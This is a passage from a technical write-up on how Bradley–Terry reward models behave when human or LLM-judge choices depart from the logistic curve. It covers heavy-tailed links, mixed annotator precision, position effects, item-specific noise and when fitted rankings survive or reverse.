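At a gap of 1, the precise group picks the better item 95.3% of the time and the noisy group 57.4%, for an average of 76.4% and log-odds of 1.17. At a gap of 3, the precise group is almost always right and the noisy group is right 71.1% of the time, for an average of 85.5% and log-odds of 1.78. Tripling the latent gap therefore raises the fitted gap by only about half.

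The log-odds curve flattens as the gap grows. For very small gaps, its slope is the average of the two groups' slopes, 1.65. For large gaps, nearly all the upsets come from the noisy group, so the slope falls to that group's 0.3. The fitted gap has no ceiling, unlike with lapses, but it grows less than a fifth as fast at large gaps as at small ones.

Each annotator here follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so a fit to any one person's answers would recover the latent scores up to a scale factor, but the pooled data don't fit the model. With items at 0, 1 and 2, a Bradley–Terry model based on the pooled choice rates for neighbouring items would predict that the top item beats the bottom one 91.2% of the time, and the actual figure is 82.2%. If the developer knows who gave which answer, fitting a separate slope for each annotator solves the problem. Without that information, the data follow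 a special case of the mixtures of Bradley–Terry models that Fang and colleagues describe, in which each hidden group has its own scores. They call these mixtures notoriously difficult to analyse. In the general form, the groups may also rank the items differently, which is a separate problem.

Real annotators seem to differ a lot in precision. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the slope of the curve relating reward gaps to choices varies sixfold across evaluators. If half a pool had a slope of 3 and half a slope of 0.5, the log-odds would rise from 1.31 to 2.30 as the gap went from 1 to 3, a factor of 1.75 instead of the 3 that a single logistic curve would give. This example overstates the effect, since most people presumably fall between the extremes. Still, the paper finds that when attention differs between evaluators, a Bradley–Terry fit can converge to the wrong scores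 even with unlimited data. It also finds that response times carry information about the size of the gap that a single label lacks, which could be useful at large gaps, where choice rates barely change.

### The Cauchy link

The standard textbook example of a heavy-tailed link is the cumulative curve of the Cauchy distribution,

F(Δ) = ½ + arctan(Δ)/π.

Thurstone's account of choice produces the Cauchy curve if the responses to each item have a Cauchy distribution instead of a normal one. A Cauchy distribution looks like a normal one in the middle but produces extreme values much more often. The difference between two independent Cauchy responses is also Cauchy, so the link is a Cauchy cumulative distribution function.

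For a positive gap, the chance of an upset is 1 − F(Δ) = arctan(1/Δ)/π. When Δ is large, arctan(1/Δ) is close to 1/Δ, so the upset rate is about 1/(πΔ). The odds are then roughly πΔ, and the fitted gap is

g(Δ) ≈ log(πΔ) = log Δ + 1.14.

Doubling any large latent gap therefore adds about 0.69 to the fitted gap. The table compares this growth with the two earlier examples.

| Latent gap Δ | Win rate, Cauchy | Fitted gap, Cauchy | Fitted gap, 10% lapses | Fitted gap, two groups of annotators |
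|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 1.75 | 1.68 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 93.7% | 2.70 | 2.82 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 96.8% | 3.42 | 2.94 | 3.72 |

The three columns of fitted gaps are similar, so it would be hard to tell from modest data which mechanism produced them. They differ clearly only at very large latent gaps. At a latent gap of 100, the fitted gap is still 2.94 with lapses, but 5.75 with the Cauchy link and about 31 with the two groups.

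A Cauchy link can also come from a mixture of annotators. Suppose each annotator follows a probit curve Φ(sΔ), and the precision s varies from person to person like the absolute value of a standard normal draw. The pooled choices then follow the Cauchy curve exactly, because the ratio of two independent standard normal variables has a Cauchy distribution. About 8% of these annotators have a precision below 0.1, and they still sometimes choose the worse response at large reward gaps, where the others almost never do. The pool can therefore have very heavy tails even if each annotator's curve has light ones.

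Statisticians have rarely built paired-comparison models on the Cauchy curve. Abbas and Aslam did so in 2009, according to *Statistical Analysis of the TM–Model via Bayesian Approach* (Aslam, Gilani and colleagues, 2012). Stern's gamma models, the more familiar family, have lighter tails. With a shape parameter r, their upset rate eventually falls in proportion to exp(−rΔ), so the log-odds curve always approaches a straight line.

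Small experiments give little reason to prefer one curve over another. The 2012 paper analyses a simulated data set with three treatments and 30 comparisons of each pair, and finds that a probit model fits it well, with a chi-squared statistic of 0.87 on one degree of freedom. When the same three win rates are checked for consistency along the chain, the statistic is 0.90 under a probit link, 0.92 under a logistic link and 0.98 under a Cauchy link, all well below the 3.84 needed to reject a curve at the usual 5% level.

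A Cauchy curve is much easier to distinguish from a logistic one than a probit curve is. For items at 0, 1 and 2, a logistic model extrapolated from the neighbouring pairs predicts that the top item beats the bottom one 90% of the time, while the Cauchy rate is 85.2%. If the neighbouring rates are known, detecting this difference takes about 370 comparisons of the outer pair, against 1,600 for the probit curve. The Cauchy link has therefore become a test case for simulations that try to learn the curve from the data.

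### What compression does to the scores

Suppose three items have latent scores of 0, 1 and 10, and people compare every pair equally often under a Cauchy link. The true upper gap is nine times the lower one, but the logistic fit gives an upper gap of 2.97 and a lower gap of 1.03, a ratio of only 2.9. The fitted scores rank the items correctly but greatly understate the best item's lead.

The most worrying consequence for a policy is that the fit understates how bad rare disasters are. Suppose a policy's answers are 1 unit better than the baseline in 90% of cases and 10 units worse in the other 10%. Its average latent score is 0.1 below the baseline. If people compared each answer only with the baseline, under a Cauchy link, its average fitted score would be 0.9 × 1.10 − 0.1 × 3.42 = 0.65 above it. An optimiser working on the fitted scores would choose such a policy over the baseline until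 disasters reached 24% of cases, but on the latent scores the policy is worse once they pass about 9%. The fit also undervalues rare large improvements, whereas with probit choices it overstates both the disasters and the improvements.

Favourites in very uneven pairs also win less often than the fitted model predicts, the opposite of the probit case. For the items at 0, 1 and 10, the logistic model predicts that the top item beats the bottom one 98.2% of the time, but the true rate is 96.8%. If we plotted how often people agree with a reward model against the model's score difference, agreement would rise and then level off below the logistic curve.

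### Evidence from human judgements

Evidence on whether human agreement levels off like this is thin and mostly indirect. Some recent results seem at first to count against levelling off. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on feedback from ordinary conversations between people and chatbots, and tests them on RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired chosen and rejected responses. Accuracy rises steadily as the test is restricted to pairs with larger score differences, and after calibration the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by less than 3% on average.

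But lapses would be compatible with both results. Suppose that 10% of answers are random and that the latent gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 5. Accuracy then rises with the threshold, from 83% over all pairs to 94% over pairs with a gap above 4. A logistic curve with its slope refitted to these data would miss the true probabilities by about 2 percentage points on average, which is within that 3%. The refitted curve puts the favourite's win rate 3 to 4 points too low at gaps between 1 and 2 and about 3 points too high at a gap of 5, so a small average error does not rule out a plateau. The benchmark's labels are also fixed in advance, so they are not a sample of fresh human choices, where lapses would show up.

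Even if agreement did level off, the cause might be the reward model's errors rather than the annotators. If the model's scores are unrelated to the truth for 10% of pairs, people will disagree with it on half of those, just as if 10% of their answers were random. *CHARM* (2025) compares the win rates that a reward model assigns to various language models with the rates implied by their human ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous chatbots. Reward models overvalued the answers of some language models, and a correction based on two of them also improved the match for models not used in the correction. Part of a large score difference may therefore reflect a bias in the reward model.

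Errors in the reward model make agreement level off below 100% only if the model is badly wrong on some pairs. If the errors are normally distributed and of similar size everywhere, and the latent gaps are also normally distributed, the curve becomes shallower but still approaches 100%.

People may also be judging by something other than what the score measures. In the delivery-vehicle data, Knox and colleagues found that a clip's total reward predicted people's choices less well than its *regret*, which is how far the clip falls short of the best the vehicle could have done from where it started. The average loss was 0.573 with regret and 0.620 with total reward, while guessing gives 0.693. A person who consistently judges by regret will look careless under a model that adds up rewards. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers steered annotators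 towards a particular preference model, and the annotators' choices then agreed with it more often than a control group's did. Carelessness alone should not depend on which criterion people have learned, so at least some of the apparent errors came from people using a different criterion.

Asking several people about the same very uneven pairs would help separate these explanations. If each person has an independent 5% chance of a careless error, a majority of five people will be wrong about once in 900 pairs. If the reward model is wrong, or people use a different criterion, the majority will still prefer the response with the lower score. Records of who gave which answer would then show whether the remaining errors come from everyone or from a few people. If everyone lapses at the same rate, each annotator errs on about 5% of very uneven pairs. In the two-group example, at a gap of 3, half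 the annotators are wrong 29% of the time and the other half about once in 8,000 comparisons.

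## Choices that treat the two items unequally: position effects and unequal noise

The logistic, probit, lapse and Cauchy curves are all symmetric: F(−Δ) = 1 − F(Δ), so two equal items each win half the time. Real judgements can break this rule. A language model acting as judge may favour whichever answer comes first, which skews the link. People may also react far more variably to some answers than to others, in which case no single link describes all the choices.

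### Why an ordinary comparison gives a symmetric curve

The choice curve F is symmetric if choices depend only on the gap Δ and not on the order of presentation. The probability that i beats j is then F(Δ), and the probability that j beats i is F(−Δ). One of the two has to win, so these probabilities add up to 1, and F(−Δ) = 1 − F(Δ).

In Thurstone's account of choice, item i wins when the difference between the two noise terms, Z = Xⱼ − Xᵢ, is smaller than the gap, so F is the cumulative distribution function of Z. If the noise terms are independent and have the same distribution, swapping them turns Z into −Z without changing its distribution, so F is again symmetric about zero. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, uses this symmetry in models where judges also say how strongly they prefer an item, and separately assumes there is no order effect.

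The link can be skewed only if the two items play different roles, such as first and second position, or a new candidate and a familiar reference. Skewed noise alone is not enough, because the logistic link is symmetric even though the double exponential noise behind it is skewed.

### A link that favours the first item

A standard example of a skewed curve is the *complementary log-log link*,

P(first wins) = 1 − exp(−exp(x)),

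where x is the first item's latent score minus the second's. It arises when the response to the first item has double exponential noise and the response to the second, say a reference answer that the judge knows well, has none.

Two equal items give x = 0, and the first one wins 1 − 1/e = 63.2% of the time. If an item is 0.3 worse than its rival but always appears first, it wins 1 − exp(−exp(−0.3)) = 52.3% of its comparisons, and the logistic fit puts it ahead by 0.09. The same reversal happens for any item that always appears first and is less than 0.37 worse than its rival. More data would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

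The error from a position effect depends on which items appear in which position. If every candidate appears first against the same reference, a better candidate still wins more often, so the fit ranks the candidates correctly and misplaces only the reference. If some items usually appear first and others usually second, the first group's fitted rewards are too high relative to the second's.

### Randomising the order

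Let a coin toss decide which item appears first. Item i then wins with probability F(Δ) half the time, when it is first, and with probability 1 − F(−Δ) the other half, when it is second. On average,

H(Δ) = ½[F(Δ) + 1 − F(−Δ)].

Replacing Δ with −Δ in H(Δ) gives ½[F(−Δ) + 1 − F(Δ)] = 1 − H(Δ), so H is symmetric. H also increases with Δ, because both F(Δ) and −F(−Δ) do. The better item therefore wins more than half of its comparisons, even if F is skewed.

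In the example, the better item wins 74.1% of the time when it appears first and 47.7% when it appears second. The average is 60.9%, which gives a fitted gap of 0.44 in the right direction. The table shows the better item's fitted lead when people compare just two items under this link. The last column shows the lead when both orders appear equally often and the model includes a position term.

| Latent gap | Better item always first | Better item always second | Random order | Both orders, with a position term |
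|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.05 | −0.09 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.81 | 1.47 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 1.93 | 2.69 | 4.66 |

Randomizing the order restores the ranking but not the logistic shape. The fitted gap is 1.47 times the latent gap Δ when Δ is small and approaches Δ + 0.69 when Δ is large, so the fit somewhat compresses large gaps relative to small ones.

A simpler kind of position effect adds the same amount b to the first item's log-odds in every comparison. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for language models that judge other models' answers. It proves that averaging over the two orders leaves the higher-scoring item in each pair more likely to be chosen but pulls each probability towards one half. It also proves that if three items are all compared with one another, no set of scores reproduces the averaged probabilities exactly, except for coincidental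 values of the latent scores. The error is often small. If a judge picks the first of two equal answers 60% of the time, b is 0.41. Random order then turns a latent gap of 1 into 0.96 and a gap of 3 into 2.93, while a fixed order would shift every fitted gap by 0.41.

### What a position intercept repairs

The alternative is to put the effect into the model:

log-odds that the first item wins = θ_first − θ_second + b.

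The extra term b is a *position intercept*. Sports statisticians add the same term to their models to represent home advantage, and models that don't assume a particular curve can include it too. Cattelan classes home advantage as a covariate of the comparison because it depends on where the teams play, not only on which teams they are. When the teams are evenly matched, the home team wins with probability exp(b)/(1 + exp(b)).

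Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, simulated comparisons in which each pair of items met once, the lower-numbered item always had the advantage, and the latent scores lay between 0 and 1. Without a term for this advantage, the largest error in the Bradley–Terry scores grew rapidly as the advantage increased, and adding more items did not eliminate it. With the term, the error changed only slightly as the advantage increased.

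To estimate b, the fit must be able to separate it from the scores. When a pair appears in both orders, half the sum of the two log-odds of choosing the same item is the score gap, and half their difference is b. Cai and colleagues give the general condition, which is that the comparisons must connect all the items and include a loop around which the order labels do not cancel. A step from the first-shown item to the second counts as +1, and a step the other way counts as −1. If a new model's answers always appear first and an old model's always second, the labels cancel around every loop, and no amount of data can separate the position effect from the difference between the two models.

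A design that meets this condition can still mislead if the link is wrong. Take again three equally spaced items with win rates of 80%, 80% and 90%, which no Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce, and suppose that position has no effect. If the better item happens to appear first in all three pairs, the model with an intercept fits perfectly, with b = 1.39 + 1.39 − 2.20 = 0.58. This implies that the first of two equal items wins 64% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders would give b = 0 and reveal the misfit.

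If position adds a constant to the log-odds and the link is otherwise logistic, the intercept removes the effect completely. With a complementary log-log link it can't, because the first item's advantage depends on the gap between the items. When the model is fitted to one pair at a time, the intercept is 0.54 for equal items, 0.92 for a gap of 1 and 2.73 for a gap of 2. If half the comparisons are between equal items and half are between items 2 apart, all in both orders, the best single intercept is 0.66. The model then predicts that the first of two equal items wins 66.0% of the time (the true figure is 63.2%) and that the better item of an unequal pair wins 97.2% of the time when it appears first (the true figure is 99.9%).

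For this link, fitting an intercept for position can also distort gaps more than randomizing the order alone. The intercept in effect averages the log-odds from the two orders, whereas a fit that ignores position averages the probabilities. If the better item almost always wins in one order, the log-odds for that order are very large, which is why the last column of the table reaches 4.66 for a latent gap of 2.

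Another source of skew is easier to repair. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) consider judges who see no difference between two answers but must choose. If such a judge picks the first answer with probability a, the first answer's recorded win rate is the rate of real preferences for it plus a times the rate of ties. Suppose a third of judgements between equal items are real ties, and undecided judges always pick the first. Under the formula Zhang and colleagues use for ties, the first item then wins two thirds of comparisons between equals. Under the same formula, a two-item fit with both orders and an intercept gives exactly three quarters of the latent gap (the log-odds among judges who have a preference), whatever its size. The intercept rises only from 0.69 for equal items to 0.81 at a gap of 2, so using a single value for all gaps loses little accuracy.

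Cai and colleagues simulated ten items and four judges, letting each judge's position effect vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of up to 1, while the fitted model assumed one effect per judge. For their adaptive method, which combines model judgements with a smaller number of human ones, the rank correlation between the fitted and true scores (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.97 to 0.93. It stayed higher than for the same method without a position term at every level of variation.

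### Position effects in people and in models

The limited human evidence suggests a small position effect. In the Chatbot Arena records that Cai and colleagues use, people chose answer A 2,771 times and answer B 2,659 times, excluding ties and cases where both were bad. A's share is 51.0%, with a 95% interval of roughly 49.7% to 52.4%. If the site assigned the two sides at random, people have at most a slight preference for one side.

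Other figures on human position bias are harder to interpret. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) finds that people preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time across 27,734 entries with randomised positions. This is evidence about position bias only if the positions were randomised before people saw the responses. Shuffling the stored responses afterwards would give 50% however biased the people were. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of social reasoning, the correct answer came second in most of the items that the human annotators saw, so how often they chose the second answer partly reflects correctness.

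Models often show larger position effects, and not always in the same direction. In *Automated Concept Discovery*, all three model judges leaned towards the second response, and claude-sonnet-4.5 picked it more than 60% of the time. *PerSo* randomised the order for 15 models. Twelve were roughly balanced, with first-option rates of 45% to 58%. The other three (Gemma-27B, DeepSeek V3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2) picked the second option in 60% to 65.5% of cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found the opposite lean in GPT-4o-mini, whose majority verdict went to the first response on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini's majority verdict went to the first response on 17 of 29, which chance could easily produce.

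Studies that show the same pair in both orders give cleaner evidence. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) had a model label 1,000 pairs from three data sets for which human choices were available. The model agreed with the human choice 63.0% of the time when the response people had chosen came first, and 69.3% when it came second. Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgements from 21 model judges, showing each pair in both orders, and the fitted position effects differed between judges in size and sign. Each judge therefore needs a separate intercept. In a pooled fit, opposite effects can cancel on average and still distort individual comparisons.

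Even a single judge's position effect may not be stable. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses 27 runs in which older model judges chose the first text between 10.9% and 92.3% of the time. In the median run, the verdict changed with the order of the texts on 40% of the items. GPT-3.5 judged the same film summaries twice on one day and picked the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other.

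The value of b implied by a first-choice rate depends on how evenly matched the pairs are. If a judge picks the first answer 40% of the time and all the pairs are even, b is −0.41. But suppose half the pairs are so unequal that order can't change the verdict, and the first answer wins 50% of those. It must then win only 30% of the even pairs, so b is −0.85, about twice as large in magnitude.

Cai and colleagues also measured the effect of ignoring order. They took the five judges most sensitive to order and kept only 5% of the swapped comparisons, so nearly all the data came in one order. A pooled fit without a position term became much worse at predicting held-out human choices, while the fits with judge-specific intercepts remained stable on all three data sets.

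### Noise that differs from item to item

Randomising the order can't help when the extra noise belongs to an item and not to a position. Some answers divide opinion, such as a joke that half the readers enjoy and the rest find tiresome, while others get much the same reaction from everyone. In Thurstone's Case III, the responses to items are independent and normally distributed, but each item has its own standard deviation sᵢ. The probability that i beats j is then

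Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(sᵢ² + sⱼ²)).

The gap alone no longer determines the probability, so no function F of the gap describes all pairs. Take three items:

| Item | Latent score | Noise s | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 3 | – | 52.6% | 65.3% | 1.18 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 47.4% | – | 92.1% | 1.40 |
| C | −1 | 0.5 | 34.7% | 7.9% | – | 0.43 |

A has the highest latent score and beats each of the others more than half the time. But B beats C far more reliably than A does, which gives B a higher average win rate. When all pairs are compared equally often, the logistic fit ranks items by average win rate, so it scores B 0.33 above A and predicts that A beats B only 41.9% of the time.

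Noise pulls all of an item's win rates towards one half, so the fit moves a noisy item towards the middle of the list. Here, A loses the top place as a result. If all three latent scores had the opposite sign, A would belong at the bottom, and the same noise would lift it above B. With the actual scores, the ranking is wrong once A's noise exceeds about 1.3, roughly two and a half times that of the others.

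These data also break a rule that holds for every symmetric link that increases with the gap. If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, the gap from A to C is at least as large as the gap from A to B or from B to C, so A should beat C at least as often as B does. Cattelan calls this *strong stochastic transitivity*. In the example, A beats C 65.3% of the time, but B beats C 92.1% of the time.

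About 50 comparisons of each pair would usually be enough to show that the logistic model fails here. But ruling out every symmetric link requires showing that A beats B more than half the time. Since A wins only 52.6% of the time, this takes about 2,900 comparisons of A with B.

A developer could instead estimate each item's noise along with its score. With n items, after fixing an origin and a unit, the model has 2n − 2 free parameters to fit n(n − 1)/2 probabilities. Three items give too few probabilities to determine the parameters, four give exactly as many probabilities as parameters, and the data can contradict the model only with five or more. Methods for fitting this model, Thurstone's Case III, go back at least to the 1950s. *Parameter estimation for the thurstone case III model* (Mackay and Chaiy, 1982) compared three estimation criteria on simulated judgements and found significant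 differences in how well they recovered the parameters.

The count also assumes that responses to different items are independent. If they can be correlated, pairwise choices no longer determine the noise of each item. Cattelan gives an example with three items whose responses have variances 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, with two of the pairs correlated. The difference between any two responses has variance 2, as it would if all three items had independent noise of variance 1. The pairwise choices therefore follow an ordinary probit curve, even though one item's responses have twice the variance of another's.

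## Ranking a fixed set of items: when the order survives and when it reverses

Building a leaderboard or choosing the best of ten candidate answers requires only the order of the items. If people compare every pair equally often, the logistic fit preserves the true order under any symmetric link that increases with the reward gap. If they compare some pairs more often than others, the fit can reverse the order.

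### Why balanced comparisons keep the order

The proof has two steps, and both use an item's *average win rate* W, which is its mean probability of beating the other items.

The first step shows that the fit ranks items by average win rate. With n items and every pair compared equally often, the win-matching condition for item i becomes

Σⱼ σ(θᵢ − θⱼ) = (n − 1)Wᵢ,

where the sum runs over the other items. Add 1/2 to both sides. On the left, this is the same as adding the term σ(θᵢ − θᵢ), in which item i meets itself. The left side is then S(θᵢ), where

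S(x) = σ(x − θ₁) + σ(x − θ₂) + … + σ(x − θₙ).

S(x) is the same increasing function for every item. Since S(θᵢ) = 1/2 + (n − 1)Wᵢ, an item with a higher average win rate has a higher fitted score. This holds however people choose, even if their choices are cyclic, with A usually chosen over B, B over C, and C over A.

The second step does the same with the true link. If F is symmetric, then F(0) = 1/2, and the function

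T(x) = F(x − u₁) + F(x − u₂) + … + F(x − uₙ)

satisfies T(uᵢ) = 1/2 + (n − 1)Wᵢ. If F rises with the gap, so does T, and an item with a higher latent score has a higher average win rate. Putting the two steps together, S(θᵢ) = T(uᵢ) for every item, so the fitted score is a rising function of the latent score.

This argument covers the probit link, the Cauchy link, careless answers and annotators of unequal precision. It also covers a skewed link if a coin toss decides which item comes first, because averaging over the two orders gives a symmetric, rising curve. The second step fails when noise differs from item to item. The average win rates can then put the items in the wrong order, and by the first step the fit will have the same wrong order.

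The fitted order is still correct when F is flat in places, as long as F never falls and the better item always wins more than half the time. For example, if people pick the better item 75% of the time however large the gap is, the fitted scores carry no information about the size of the gaps but still put the items in the right order.

With a finite data set, the first step applies to the recorded wins. If every pair has met equally often, the logistic fit ranks the items by their number of wins. In the chess tournament that Zermelo analyzed, each of the eleven masters played every other master twice, so his scores had to rank them in the same order as the points table.

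### From row sums to reward models

In the early 1960s, statisticians studied this way of ranking as "row sums", since they put the results in a table with one row per item and ranked the items by their row totals. Bühlmann and Huber's 1963 theorem on win totals is part of this work. It doesn't conflict with the proof above, because with unlimited balanced data the totals give the right order even under links for which they leave out some information about the scores.

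The result reached machine learning through work on combining pairwise data into rankings, including a 2014 paper by Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) then applied it to reward models in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They prove (Theorem 3.1) that, with unlimited comparisons of uniformly chosen pairs, the logistic fit ranks the alternatives by average win rate. They call this rate the Borda count, after a voting rule that produces an equivalent ranking.

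Their theorem also allows a penalty on large scores, (λ/2)Σθᵢ². Without the penalty, the fitted score of an item that always wins would grow without limit. In the proof above, the penalty adds a multiple of x to S(x). S(x) still increases with x, so the order is unaffected. The theorem assumes that the model can give each alternative any score, which a neural network scoring thousands of responses cannot always do.

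### When annotators disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues focused less on the shape of the link than on data sets that mix judgements made for different reasons. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a choice but that the reward model is not given, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or mood. In their formal model, each alternative a has a utility u(a, z) that depends on the context z, and the person picks the alternative with the higher utility. All the randomness in the data comes from not knowing z. Thurstone's model is a special case in which z is the momentary noise in a person's responses.

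If hidden context acts like noise that is independent and identically distributed across alternatives, the fitted model ranks the alternatives by mean utility. This is their Theorem 3.2. It follows from the second step of the proof, with F as the distribution of the difference between two noise terms.

When people really want different things, the ranking by average win rate can differ from the ranking by mean utility. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions and learns from their feedback. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when an answer mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 10, mentioning it raises mean utility by 1.2. But the 80% vote against it, so the logistic fit scores the answer that mentions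 the grant 1.39 below the one that doesn't.

No method that uses only the votes can solve this. If the low-income students gained only 3 units, the mean utility of mentioning the grant would be −0.2, but every vote would be the same. Such a method has to give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally (Theorem 3.4) that no procedure that learns from comparisons alone can always recover the order of mean utilities.

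They also show that the fit instead averages the share of all alternatives that the person likes less than alternative a, taken over contexts. This mean is the average win rate of a. The fit thus replaces each person's utility with its percentile among that person's own utilities. However much a student would gain from the Pell Grant information, they can only move it from the bottom of their list to the top.

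Whether this is a flaw depends on the case. Using percentiles discounts a minority's high stakes, as in the example. It also limits the influence of people with extreme tastes, and the paper warns that catering to them could be quite dangerous.

The paper tests the prediction on a simulated set of alternatives spread evenly between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an alternative at position a is worth a to everyone. From 0.8 upwards, it is worth 2a in half of the judgements and nothing in the other half, so its mean utility is still a. The alternative at 1 has the highest mean utility, but its average win rate is only 0.55, the same as for the alternative at 0.45. An alternative just below 0.8 has an average win rate of 0.9. The fitted scores closely followed the average win rates.

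The fitted ranking can differ from the ranking by mean utility even when the majority in every pair prefers the alternative with the higher mean utility. In the previous section's example of unequal noise, every majority agreed with the latent scores, but the fit still put B above A.

That example also shows that the order of two items can depend on what else is on the list. A ranks above B when people compare only those two, but B ranks above A once C is added. This can't happen if one symmetric rising link governs all the choices, because the two-step proof works for any list. In that case, adding or removing items, or entering the same item several times, doesn't change the order of the rest.

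With limited data, a company can still improve its chance of the top place on a leaderboard by submitting copies of a model, even if voters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, which studies leaderboards such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) that fit Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes and rank models by score. Each copy collects its own votes and so has its own chance of a lucky result. This advantage would disappear with unlimited votes.

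Annotators can also gain by lying. An annotator who wants answer X to rank above its close rival Y can vote for a much weaker answer Z whenever Z appears against Y. This lowers Y's average win rate and leaves X's unchanged. Voting theorists have long known about this weakness of the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward learning shares it.

Their experiment with real data used HH-RLHF, in which half of the labels record which answer is more helpful and the other half which is less harmful. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. They also checked how often each model agreed with people about which answer to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

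| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a distribution of scores and a cautious ranking | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The combined model falls between the other two, as it would if it averaged two kinds of votes. This isn't a direct test of the theorem, because the reward model scored new answers and people had not compared every pair. The last row shows the paper's proposed remedy, a model that learns a distribution of utilities for each answer and ranks answers by a very low percentile of it. An answer that is helpful but harmful has a wide distribution and therefore a low rank. This halves the rate of harmful preferences and lowers agreement on helpfulness by two points.

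### Two chains that reverse the order

Suppose again that everyone shares the same latent scores and the same link, but the comparison schedule is uneven. Four items have latent scores of 0, 1, 1.9 and 2, and choices follow a probit curve. People compare only the items scored 0 and 1, 1 and 2, and 0 and 1.9.

These comparisons form a chain with no loops, so each fitted gap equals the log-odds g of its pair. The item at 1.9 is one step from the item at 0 and gets a score of g(1.9) = 3.52. The item at 2 is two steps from the item at 0 and gets g(1) + g(1) = 1.67 + 1.67 = 3.34, so the fitted model ranks it below the item at 1.9, even though it is the better item.

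| Latent score | Average win rate over all pairs | Fitted score, three pairs compared | Fitted score, all pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 39.5% | 1.67 | 1.77 |
| 1.9 | 74.9% | 3.52 | 3.32 |
| 2 | 78.6% | 3.34 | 3.48 |

The fitted model predicts that the item at 2 beats the item at 1.9 in 45.4% of comparisons, while the true rate is 54.0%. More data on the same three pairs will not correct this reversal.

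The item at 1.9 wins 97.1% of its comparisons and the item at 2 only 84.1%, but the item at 2 has a stronger opponent. A logistic fit corrects for the strength of opponents, and would recover the scores 1.9 and 2 exactly if choices were logistic. With probit choices the correction is too small, because the log-odds of a choice grow more than proportionally with the gap in latent score. A comparison across a gap of 1.9 adds 1.85 to the fitted score per unit of latent score, while comparisons across gaps of 1 add only 1.67 per unit. Any item with a latent score between about 1.82 and 2 would get a higher fitted score than the item at 2 if people compared it only with the item at 0.

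Under a heavy-tailed link, the log-odds curve bends the other way, which puts an item reached by one large step at a disadvantage. For example, suppose choices follow the Cauchy curve, the items are at 0, 2, 4 and 5, and people compare 0 with 2, 2 with 4, and 0 with 5. The item at 5 gets a fitted reward of g(5) = 2.70. The item at 4 is connected to 0 through the item at 2, so it gets g(2) + g(2) = 3.51 and ranks above the item at 5.

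This reversal is much larger than the probit one. The fitted model gives the item at 5 a 30.9% chance of beating the item at 4, but the true rate is 75%. An item that people compared only with the item at 0 would need a latent score of about 10.9 to rank above the item at 4. If people compared all six pairs, the order would be correct, since the item at 5 has an average win rate of 86.2%, compared with 67.5% for the item at 4.

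Both reversals happen because the additivity condition fails. One long step gives a higher score than several short steps covering the same distance if g bends upwards for positive gaps, and a lower score if g flattens. The direction of the error therefore depends on the link, so someone who doesn't know the link can't tell which of two items the schedule has favoured.

### What rules out a reversal

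Even when the link is unknown, the schedule guarantees the order of two items if both have met each of the remaining items in the same proportions. The two must have at least one opponent in common, but one may have appeared ten times as often as the other, and they may have met each other any number of times or never.

To see why, let item a be better than item b, and suppose the fit scored b at least as high as a. It would then predict that a wins at most half of its meetings with b, which is too few. By the win-matching condition, a's total predicted wins must equal its total true wins, so the fit would have to predict too many wins for a against the other items. But b's predicted win rates against those items are at least as high as a's, and its true rates are lower. The fit would therefore predict too many wins for b against both a and the other items, which breaks the win-matching condition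 for b. If a and b never met, the same argument works with the shared opponents alone.

Balanced comparisons meet this requirement for every pair of items. Comparisons on a site that shows popular items more often also meet it, as long as the site chooses both items in each comparison independently with the same popularity weights. The two chains do not meet it at all, because the contenders share no opponents.

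Comparing the two contenders directly also helps. In both examples, the right order returns once people compare them about a tenth as often as each of the other pairs. So few comparisons are enough because lopsided results only weakly constrain a score. In the probit example, lowering the score of the item at 1.9 from 3.52 to 3.39 makes the two contenders' scores equal, but it changes that item's predicted win rate against the item at 0 by only 0.4 percentage points.

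Reversals of this kind also need large gaps. Because g(−Δ) = −g(Δ), a smooth log-odds curve is nearly straight close to zero. Hays and colleagues report that the top model on Arena beat the twentieth-ranked model 58% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.323. If a chain reached the twentieth model in two equal steps, the fitted gap would be 0.326 under a Cauchy link and 0.322 under a probit link. With 300 votes on a pair, sampling error typically moves the log-odds by about 0.12, so at the top of such a leaderboard it matters far more than the shape of the link. The risk of reversal is greater in data that connect excellent items to terrible ones through a few direct comparisons.

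### A reversal that depends on the estimator

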